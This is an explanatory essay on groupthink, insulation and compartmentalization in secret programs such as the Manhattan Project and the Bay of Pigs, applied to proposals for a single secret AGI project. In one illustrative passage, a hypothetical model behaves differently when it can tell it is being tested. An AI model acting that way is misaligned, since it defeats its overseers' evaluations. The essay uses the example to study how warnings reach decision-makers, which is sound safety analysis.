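# Groupthink and insulated judgment in secret high-stakes technology programs

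## Secret programs and the proposal for a single AGI project

Governments have developed some of their most dangerous technologies in secret. The United States built the atomic bomb this way during the Second World War, and the hydrogen bomb a few years later. In such programs, a small number of people make the main decisions, and few outsiders know enough to object. Psychologists, sociologists and historians have studied how these conditions affect judgment. Their best-known idea is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a group's striving for agreement displaces critical appraisal of its options. Groups can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as when the person who knows a crucial fact works in another building or keeps quiet.

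These questions now also apply to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some writers and officials have proposed that the United States develop AGI in one national project with military-grade secrecy, or have predicted that it will.

### How a state keeps a program secret

Classification is the official labeling of information as secret. The United States uses three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much officials expect disclosure to damage national security. A separate law has covered nuclear weapons information since 1946. This information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has looked at it.

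A person needs official permission, called a clearance, to see a given class of secret information. Investigators first look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The government can later withdraw the clearance, and the holder then loses any job that requires it.

To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a "need to know", meaning a reason to see that particular document for their own work. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance for weapons design has no such reason to read Top Secret files on submarines. Compartmentalization builds this rule into the organization by dividing secret work so that each person learns only what their own task requires. The most sensitive intelligence stays inside guarded rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), where staff leave their phones at the door. These measures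 limit what any one spy or careless talker can give away.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, combined these elements. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran it from September 1942, under a small Military Policy Committee chaired by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the weapons. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most of them learned what they had been making only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman himself had been an outsider in 1943, when he was a senator investigating waste in war production. He asked about one of the plants, and dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to.

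### Who wants a single project, and who does not

In a single AGI project, one organization, national or international, would do all development of the most advanced AI in its territory. The state might or might not own the project, and its degree of secrecy could vary. People who invoke the Manhattan Project often mean a project that is centralized, state-owned and secret, but sometimes they mean only that the government should spend a great deal of money.

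The idea reached Washington through the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and ThePrint described it as known for hawkish proposals. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority for the project in defense supply. This would pay several companies to go faster, but it does not clearly call for them to merge. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, spoke of a public-private partnership and quicker permits for data centers. The Manhattan Project comparison caught on anyway. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) noted that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling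 the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025.

A few months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner had described something closer to a true single project. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, relays his account that he was dismissed for seeking outside experts' comments on a safety document. He then started an AGI investment fund and published a long essay series, Situational Awareness. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would begin by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture that would work for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work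 in a SCIF, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave.

Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also defends it. Private companies, he argues, cannot protect their models from Chinese espionage. Elected governments and not chief executives should command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence. And companies that compete with one another will find it hard to slow down when safety requires it. He imagines a moment when tests of a new system give ambiguous results and the leadership must choose whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle this well. In a footnote he adds that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that a new one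 should not repeat this. (That overstates it a little: the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders in 1944.)

The most careful case against a single project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), is tentative. Hadshar and Davidson compared one Western project with several and found it unclear how centralizing would affect the race with China or the security of the models. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but regulation might achieve much of that. Competitors also have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research. Pausing at the crucial time might be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if it had a larger lead. Their best guess is that centralizing would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They hold this view loosely,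 but say that anyone very confident of the opposite is making a mistake.

Most of Hadshar and Davidson's argument concerns coups and dictatorship, but part of it bears on the quality of safety decisions (choices to proceed, delay or stop when a step might cause serious harm). They argue that with a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. They also doubt that checks and balances built into the project would make up for this, since the project could abandon them once it was powerful enough. They offer no cases or data for either point, and the history of earlier secret programs is the obvious place to look for some.

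Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a large national program but object to a secret one. Matt Chessen was a diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Their model is Apollo, the public, civilian program that put people on the Moon, which like the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year. They think secret, militarized development would destroy public trust in AI and provoke the race it was meant to win. But people running a public program can still make bad decisions. NASA, which ran Apollo, launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after a contractor's engineers had advised against it.

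The debate over government control of AI has intensified in 2026. Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for state control or ownership. Ackerman (2026) took the opposite side in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a country cannot leave to oligarchs. Nationalization would not by itself produce a single project, since a state can own several competing laboratories.

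Gibbons points out that the heads of the leading AI companies already make decisions on their own that could eventually harm millions of people. The alternative to a single project is therefore not open debate.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No single AGI project exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field and compete hard, and each has unreleased models. The federal government's role has still grown quickly, mostly through improvised measures.

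In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. In October the legal site Lawfare judged that this amounts to licensing in practice, in an analysis called *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Outsiders cannot easily check how the system works. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

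At the end of September, President Trump met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), described the accord as self-policing. Six leading developers have joined it, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, and the government may let the industry set up its own safety and security standards body. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work, but only in collaboration with the government and others.

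Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but by mid-October it was telling AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has since set a December 31 deadline for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors.

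*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4, gives that deadline and describes three bills now before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. In early 2025, by contrast, Axios (2025) found broad support in Washington for outcompeting China but little for regulating AI.

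The state has therefore moved toward supervising several companies, and all three bills assume that several will remain. Aschenbrenner predicted that the single project would start between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast could still come true. An intelligence chief at the head of the federal effort and a release system with unpublished rules would make a later turn to secrecy easier, but neither is evidence that anyone has decided on one.

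### What a warning has to get through

Suppose that someone inside a program, secret or not, has seen a sign of danger. Before it can change a safety decision, six things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. Someone joins it with the other facts that give it meaning.
3. A person who understands it says so.
4. Colleagues and managers pass it upward.
5. The people who decide believe it.
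6. They act on it.

Aschenbrenner's imagined dilemma can serve as an example. A tester sees that a new model has given odd answers on one test. These mean little until somebody connects them with another team's finding that the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The tester then has to raise the concern while everyone else is preparing the next training run. A manager has to include it in the director's briefing without softening it so much that it loses its meaning. The director has to take it seriously despite a report that a rival is catching up, and then postpone or change the run, even though every plan and budget assumes it will start on time.

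A warning is lost if any step fails, so modest failure rates add up. If each of the six steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 26 percent of warnings get through. If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, about 53 percent do. Real steps are not independent. A manager who expects the director to ignore a warning will be slower to pass it on, and a tester who has watched that happen may stop looking for problems. Even so, a remedy aimed at one step, such as a hotline for worried staff, may achieve little if the trouble lies at another.

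It also suggests that outsiders are useful as a second route for warnings. If that route is as good as the first and wholly independent of it, the chance that at least one warning gets through rises from 26 to about 46 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because both routes often lead to the same director.

Many warnings are wrong, and a program that stopped for each of them would never finish anything. A director may also believe a warning and go ahead for good reasons. But sound warnings need a fair hearing before the decision, and it is hard to judge whether they got one once everyone knows how things turned out.

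### Secrecy is not the same as insulation

Insulation is the separation of a deciding group from outsiders who could inform or criticize it. Secrecy is one common cause, but a group with no secrets can also insulate itself by inviting only people who agree with it or by dismissing its critics as ignorant. A secret program can reduce its insulation, for example by giving clearances to skeptical outside scientists and asking them to review its plans.

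Discussions of secret programs often conflate practices that affect warnings differently. Secrecy toward outsiders keeps the public, rival experts and most legislators from learning what a program is doing. Its main harm is that these people can't warn of problems they don't know about. Compartmentalization limits what insiders know, and it does harm mainly by making it harder for any of them to connect one fact with another. The two need not go together. A start-up may hide its product from outsiders while letting every employee read every document.

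Confidential deliberation is a narrower kind of secrecy, in which the members of a group agree not to reveal who said what. Juries deliberate this way after hearing the evidence in open court. The practice may well encourage warnings, since officials can admit doubts without having them reported in the press. Publishing the minutes could therefore make members more guarded, and it would not help a tester whose clearance does not cover another team's results.

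## Groupthink: the theory and its tests

Insulation is one of several conditions that Janis blamed for bad decisions by able people. His best-known example was the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles armed and trained by the CIA landed on the south coast of Cuba to set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, and President Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid.

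Janis published his theory of groupthink in 1971 and developed it in books over the next two decades. The word soon entered everyday speech, where it often just means agreeing too readily. But Janis meant a specific sequence of causes and effects, and researchers have tried ever since to find out whether it occurs.

### From a friendly group to a bad decision

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full groupthink sequence, which begins with a cohesive group, one whose members like each other and value belonging to it. Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favored option, it has no settled method for weighing options, or its members share the same background and outlook. Stress adds to the danger. It can come from an outside threat, when members see little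 hope of a better solution than the leader's, or from a loss of confidence caused by a recent failure, a very hard task, or a moral dilemma.

Janis argued that under these conditions members begin to seek agreement for its own sake, because it keeps up their morale while they share responsibility for a frightening choice. He looked for eight symptoms of this. Much of his evidence on the Bay of Pigs came from the memoirs of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff who opposed the invasion. The examples below come from Janis's *Groupthink*, an early version of his argument.

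| Symptom | Janis's example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
| Explaining warnings away | Some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was four more weeks. |
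| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright gave his misgivings at Kennedy's invitation, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions. |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers took Castro's army and air force to be feeble, and Castro to be not smart enough to put down an uprising. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let CIA officials rebut each doubt at once. When he polled the meeting, he skipped Schlesinger. |
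| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected strongly in a memorandum but asked only a few timid questions in meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara held widely different assumptions about the plan. |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told Schlesinger not to push his objections any further. |

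The symptoms in turn produce seven defects in how the group decides. The group considers too few options and does not think through all its aims. It does not re-examine its preferred option when new risks appear, or reconsider the options it has rejected. It gathers little information, favors information that supports its preference, and makes no plans for setbacks. These defects make a good outcome unlikely, though still possible.

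By 1989, Janis was insisting that to diagnose groupthink, an investigator should find practically all of its symptoms, together with its causes and the resulting defects in decision-making. The theory is mostly about warnings that somebody in or near the group could already give, and applies less to dangers that nobody has noticed.

### What secrecy did at the Bay of Pigs

Janis also counted Rusk as a mindguard, because Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group who had learned of the plan. One was Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau. The CIA's *New Book* (1967), an internal memorandum about Hilsman's memoirs, summarizes his account. Hilsman found out that something was being planned only when Allen Dulles, the CIA director, made a passing remark in a meeting. He told Rusk that the plan must depend on Cubans rising against Castro,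 and asked to have his analysts study the question. Rusk refused because the operation was so secret. The CIA had not told Robert Amory, the head of its own analysts, about the plan either.

Groupthink is harder to diagnose here because Rusk, who may have wanted to spare the president an argument, was also following a secrecy rule. Such a rule can shield a group from dissent, as a mindguard does, even when its members can't stand each other.

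The project had its own intelligence unit, but nobody was in a position to check its work. Warner (1998), in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair*, describes how the regular intelligence section of the same branch could not see all the sources and did not know about the invasion plan. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, thought the unit's analysts had become so absorbed in the invasion that their judgment suffered. In the *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, he faulted the agency for never asking experienced people outside the project for a cold appraisal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said they had received the final plan only orally, which prevented their staffs from studying it in the normal way. Kirkpatrick believed the government's existing intelligence reports gave clear warning. They put Castro's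 army at 32,000 men and the militia at 200,000. Secrecy still shut out the government's own experts even though American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' training for more than three months.

Kirkpatrick's colleagues did not accept this verdict. Tracy Barnes, who had helped direct the operation, replied that the landing failed because Kennedy canceled an air strike that should have destroyed Castro's remaining planes. Kirkpatrick and a separate presidential inquiry concluded that the exiles could not have held their beachhead much longer even with control of the air. Warner thinks that Kirkpatrick and Barnes were talking past each other, and offers a different explanation that draws on the historian Piero Gleijeses. The White House believed that the exiles, if beaten, could slip away and fight on as guerrillas. CIA officials said they believed this too, but tacitly assumed that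 Kennedy would send in American troops. This apparent agreement fits Janis's illusion of unanimity rather well.

But declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs that appeared in the quarter century after he wrote cast doubt on his idea that a wish to keep the group together drove the decision. They suggest that Kennedy judged the options mainly by the political damage they might do. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a guide to the official documents, the president repeatedly sent the plan back for reassessment. The Joint Chiefs told McNamara in January that it did not assure success. Rusk argued for delay at a White House meeting in February. Kennedy worried about drawing the United States openly into a war, but also about the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles and being accused of wasting the last good chance to remove Castro.

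In March Kennedy asked for a less visible operation. The CIA moved the landing from Trinidad, a port near mountains where guerrillas could hide, to a swamp, although the Joint Chiefs preferred the original site. Kennedy then asked whether the force could still turn to guerrilla warfare if the invasion failed. Richard Bissell, who directed the project, told him that it would have to be withdrawn by sea. Yet the presidential inquiry found that Kennedy and his senior officials had approved the invasion partly because they thought guerrilla warfare was still an option.

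Political motives explain better than groupthink why Kennedy kept asking for a smaller and quieter invasion. But they do not rule groupthink out, because advisers who can see that canceling a plan would hurt a president politically have a good reason to say little about their doubts.

### Historical cases as tests

A single case is a weak test of a theory. Janis worked from five failures that he attributed to groupthink (Pearl Harbor, the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs, the escalation in Vietnam and the Watergate cover-up) and two successes (the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962). In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed the attempts to check Janis's interpretation of these cases and to add new ones.

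Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested the last step of the theory, from defective decision-making to bad outcomes, in 1987. They looked for the seven defects in how American presidents and their advisers made decisions during 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. Crises with more defects turned out worse for American interests and led to more international conflict. This supports the idea that careful procedure improves outcomes, but it does not show what caused the defects. A rushed or badly informed group could have most of them without any striving for agreement.

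In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases to look for the causes of groupthink. He split the missile crisis in two, classing the quick first decision to respond with force as groupthink and the careful choice of a naval blockade as sound. That gave him six groupthink decisions and two sound ones. All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither condition could distinguish the groupthink decisions from the sound ones. This does not refute Janis, who never claimed that cohesion was enough to cause groupthink, but a set of cases with no loosely knit groups cannot show that cohesion matters. The best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promoted a favored option, and members who resembled one another.

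The six remaining conditions were only slightly more common in the groupthink decisions than in the two sound ones. Aldag and Fuller counted them in 21 of 36 possible instances (58 percent) in the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42 percent) in the sound ones. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the groupthink figure would have been 15 of 30, or 50 percent.

McCauley also found that at the Bay of Pigs and over Vietnam, some members went along in public while privately keeping their doubts. Janis had mainly described people who silence their doubts even to themselves. The difference matters for repairing such a group, because a leader can draw out private doubts by asking the right person in the right way, but only if someone in the group still has them.

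The political psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues ran the most thorough historical test, reported in *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock and Peterson, 1992). They studied ten decisions, Janis's seven and three more that he had named as candidates. They used a Q-sort, in which a coder ranked a fixed set of statements by how well each described a group as a particular historian had portrayed it. They then compared the rankings with ideal profiles of groupthink, other kinds of poor decision-making and careful deliberation. Esser reports that the results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Of the other three, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also matched groupthink, but the American rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship that Cambodia had seized, and the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran did not.

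Tetlock's team also estimated the strength of each link in the chain with a statistical model. Faults in the group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to the defects. Cohesion and stressful circumstances had weak links at best. But ten decisions are few for such a model. The model also combined insulation with leadership and procedure, so its results could not show whether insulation did any harm by itself.

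### Student groups in the laboratory

Unlike historians, experimenters can change one condition and hold the rest steady. Esser found eleven laboratory studies from the theory's first 25 years. In an early one, run in 1977, Matie Flowers gave teams of undergraduates a problem about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order in class, and gave each member some facts that the others lacked. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to invite discussion and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and brought out more of the facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference.

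Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment asked student teams to decide in what order a company should lay off six employees. Directive leaders again reduced the number of proposals. When a directive leader announced a preference early, the team tended to accept it, though members privately agreed with it less. Students who had not worked together before held back more of what they knew than students who had, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

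Janis had conceded something close to this. Earlier studies had suggested to him that people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid to speak up in it. But he thought they also began to conform unconsciously, becoming inclined to believe whatever the group favored. Counting the facts people mention would not detect that kind of conformity. Janis also listed self-censorship as a symptom of groupthink, however, and the laboratory evidence fairly consistently contradicts him on that point.

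Only one study in Esser's review looked at insulation. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari (1986) had business students compete in a management simulation, used questionnaires to measure how insulated, cohesive and leader-driven each team was, and estimated how these qualities influenced one another. They did not cut any team off from outsiders. More insulated teams considered fewer options and made worse decisions, as Janis would expect, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, contrary to his theory. The direction of cause is uncertain too, since a team that knows it is doing badly might well look for help. None of the students worked under anything like a clearance system. This study and a handful of reexamined historical cases are very thin evidence about insulation, the condition that matters most in secret programs.

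Researchers have run many more tests of cohesion, and these have given the theory little support. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relation between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. They did find weak evidence that cohesion was harmful in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) came closer to the conditions Janis had in mind by adding a threat. They told some groups that a video of them would be shown in training classes if they performed badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did loosely knit groups under no threat. In a further experiment, threatened groups did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure, which suggests that fear of looking bad contributed to the poor decisions.

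The evidence that procedure matters is somewhat stronger. John Courtright (1978) told some teams that time was short and cooperation necessary, and others that arguing was the best way to solve a problem. Cohesive teams given the first instructions voiced the least disagreement. In a 1991 study by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, students playing prison administrators dealt with the aftermath of a riot. Those who expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women.

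Won-Woo Park attempted a much broader test in 2000. According to Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), Park had participants role-play a decision and checked 23 links that the model predicts. Two came out as predicted, seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction, and the other 14 showed no clear effect. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23, so the seven reversals are hard to dismiss as noise. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were only partially correct, which Aldag considers far too kind. Defenders who discount Park's result because a role-play with little at stake is a weak imitation of a war cabinet should be equally cautious about laboratory findings that support the theory.

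### The charge of hindsight

Aldag and Fuller mainly object to how investigators identify groupthink. Investigators usually start with a disaster and then search the record for symptoms. Most groups that reach a decision will show some of these symptoms, because members come to agree and feel confident about what they have agreed on. Experiments have also shown that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process behind it was bad. Investigators cannot learn what causes fiascoes by studying only fiascoes, because successful groups may have behaved in the same way.

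They also question the finding about leaders, which has the most consistent support. If a leader pushes one option and discourages discussion of others, the group will discuss fewer options almost by definition. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it matters less in practice. Someone who wants to hear warnings still needs to know that announcing a preference early can keep a group from raising facts, and Flowers directly counted the facts that groups raised.

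The 1992 study by Tetlock's team partly answers the charge of hindsight. The attempt to free the hostages in Iran was a notorious failure, yet its profile did not match groupthink, so the method did not simply diagnose groupthink whenever the result was bad. An earlier and looser study of the same mission had found all eight symptoms. Esser sides with the later study and warns that careless use would turn groupthink into a label that explains little.

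Esser nevertheless thought in 1998 that it was too early to judge the theory. Researchers had not agreed on how to create cohesion in a laboratory, and some experiments had produced groups whose members hardly thought of themselves as a group. The questionnaires were also poor. On one commercial test, the reliability of the scales for single symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that the questions about a symptom agreed perfectly. Measurements this unreliable could hide a real effect. Esser, who had coded the Challenger launch as groupthink, also argued that a case need not show every symptom, just as a patient can have a disease without every sign of it. That is reasonable in medicine because doctors often have an independent test for the disease, but no such test exists for groupthink, and Janis had explicitly rejected so loose a standard.

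Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the groupthink model's 24 variables, and in 2022 Aldag still thought the shortage of research remarkable. Even so, at a historians' conference in January 2026, Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, called it probably the theory most relevant to diplomatic history.

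In 2005 the social psychologist Robert Baron accepted that the tests had failed to confirm Janis's list of causes, but argued that the symptoms are real and far more common than Janis supposed. Pressure to conform, suppressed doubts and contempt for outsiders turn up in ordinary groups, including ones that are neither close-knit nor in a crisis. In Baron's view, the symptoms arise mainly when members identify with the group, the group has a visible norm about what to think, and members doubt their own ability to judge the question. This would explain why experiments found so little difference between cohesive teams and others, since both may have had the problem. It also makes the theory less useful for identifying which groups are in danger. If he is right, having quarrelsome staff would not protect a secret program, and its newest members, who know the least about the work, might be the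 quickest to give up their doubts.

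## How dividing knowledge hides dangers

Groupthink research is mostly about people who have doubts and suppress them. Compartmentalization can hide a danger earlier, before anyone has a doubt. One person sees a sign of danger but lacks the fact that would make it alarming, while someone in another compartment knows that fact but never sees the sign. Neither is conforming or keeping quiet, because neither has anything to report, so even a leader who sincerely asked for criticism would hear none.

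General Groves made this division of knowledge the rule of the Manhattan Project. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called it "the very heart of security". The rule is a problem for safety because somebody has to decide beforehand what each person needs to know, and that decision will not account for dangers nobody has foreseen.

### Uranium storage at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the isotope that Los Alamos wanted for a bomb, from the far more common uranium-238. Enough uranium-235 in one place forms a critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. If this happened in a storeroom, the burst of radiation could kill people nearby, though there would be nothing like the explosion of a bomb.

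In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who had been a young physicist at Los Alamos, described how the laboratory learned that Oak Ridge was heading for such an accident while looking into another problem. By his account, Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to see why. The Army wanted to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go, probably in 1944. As Segrè walked through the plant, workers wheeled past a large bottle of green water, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would. He then asked whether it wouldn't explode, which nobody there had considered.

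The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much of the purified material. This reasoning was sensible except that it missed an effect of water that was common knowledge at Los Alamos. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a solution becomes dangerous at a far smaller quantity. By modern figures, a bare metal sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to become critical, while a solution in a tank surrounded by water can need less than one kilogram.

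J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Two groups at the laboratory calculated how much uranium could safely come together, one for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then took the results to Oak Ridge and found things worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large lot of boxes in one room, but not the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Each pile might have looked acceptable to the people in charge of it. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes farther apart.

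The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them. He added, using a line Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the physics was explained. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

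Feynman told this story decades later, as a practiced storyteller and its hero, and his claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up is too strong. The designers of Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium by another method, appear to have recognized the hazard early, but the research group on safe quantities there dates only from late 1945, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*. *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of Feynman's work on amplifiers, describes his task at Oak Ridge as preventing disasters caused by inexpert technicians. That description is somewhat unfair to the technicians, who were handling the material correctly according to what they had been told.

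### How quickly connections disappear

A small calculation gives a feel for the problem. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real program. Suppose that two facts together reveal a danger, and that a program has *n* compartments. Each fact is known in each compartment with probability *p*, independently of everything else. A given compartment then holds both facts with probability *p*², and the chance that at least one compartment holds both is

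1 − (1 − *p*²)^*n*

The table applies this to 20 compartments and adds the chance that both facts are known somewhere in the program, whether together or apart.

| Chance that a given compartment knows a given fact | Both facts known somewhere | Both facts known in one compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 56% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the top row, an investigator who later searched all the files would probably find everything needed to foresee the accident, but the chance that at least one compartment had enough information to foresee it is only about one in five. If recognizing the danger takes three facts, that chance falls to 2 percent. Halfway down the table, sharing each fact twice as widely roughly triples the chance of a connection, so loosening the rules even modestly can help a great deal when knowledge is very divided.

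The formula assumes independence, so it understates the chance that someone will connect related facts, which the same specialists tend to need. People also spread knowledge when they change jobs, eat lunch together or report to the same managers. But security officers try hardest to separate facts that would reveal something important when combined, and in weapons work these may be the same facts that reveal a hazard. How neutrons behave in uranium-235 explains both why a bomb explodes and why a bottle of solution might kill somebody. At Oak Ridge the rule therefore kept apart the facts that workers needed to put together, and for such facts the formula overstates the chance that someone will connect them.

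It also assumes, optimistically, that people whose compartment holds both facts will connect them. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption, with discouraging results.

### When the facts are in the same room

A hidden profile is a problem whose right answer appears only when group members combine facts that each holds alone. The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) reported the original experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They put 228 students into groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. By those ratings, candidate A was the best, with eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good attributes, eight neutral and four bad.

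In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. In half of these groups, B looked best to every member, because each person read all of B's good points and just one of the bad. In the other half, two members read descriptions that favored B and two read descriptions that favored C. The members of each group still had all the information between them. The experimenters warned the students that other members might know things they did not.

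When every member had read all the information, 83 percent of groups chose A, compared with 18 percent of groups whose members had each read only part of it. Discussion often made matters worse. Where the descriptions favored B, support for B rose from 61 percent of members before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to argue more and so uncover A's merits, but these groups chose A only 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups that leaned toward B from the start. That difference was too small to mean much, and later experiments did find that dissent helped. In all seven groups that correctly chose A despite divided information, at least two members had happened to prefer A before the discussion.

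Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. A fact that one member knows then comes up 30 percent of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Stasser and Titus added that people tend to recall and argue for information that supports their current preference. In the groups with divided information, members remembered more good things about the winner after the discussion than before, most of which they had already read. They did not remember significantly more bad things, although these were most of what their colleagues could have told them.

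In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering more than 3,000 groups. On average, groups mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one member held. The gap was about two standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. If that is a ratio of odds, as is usual in this kind of analysis, then two-thirds of groups facing a hidden profile would fail to solve a problem that 80 percent of fully informed groups solved. Groups did better when they shared more of the facts that only one member held, and it made no overall difference whether they met in person or talked through computers.

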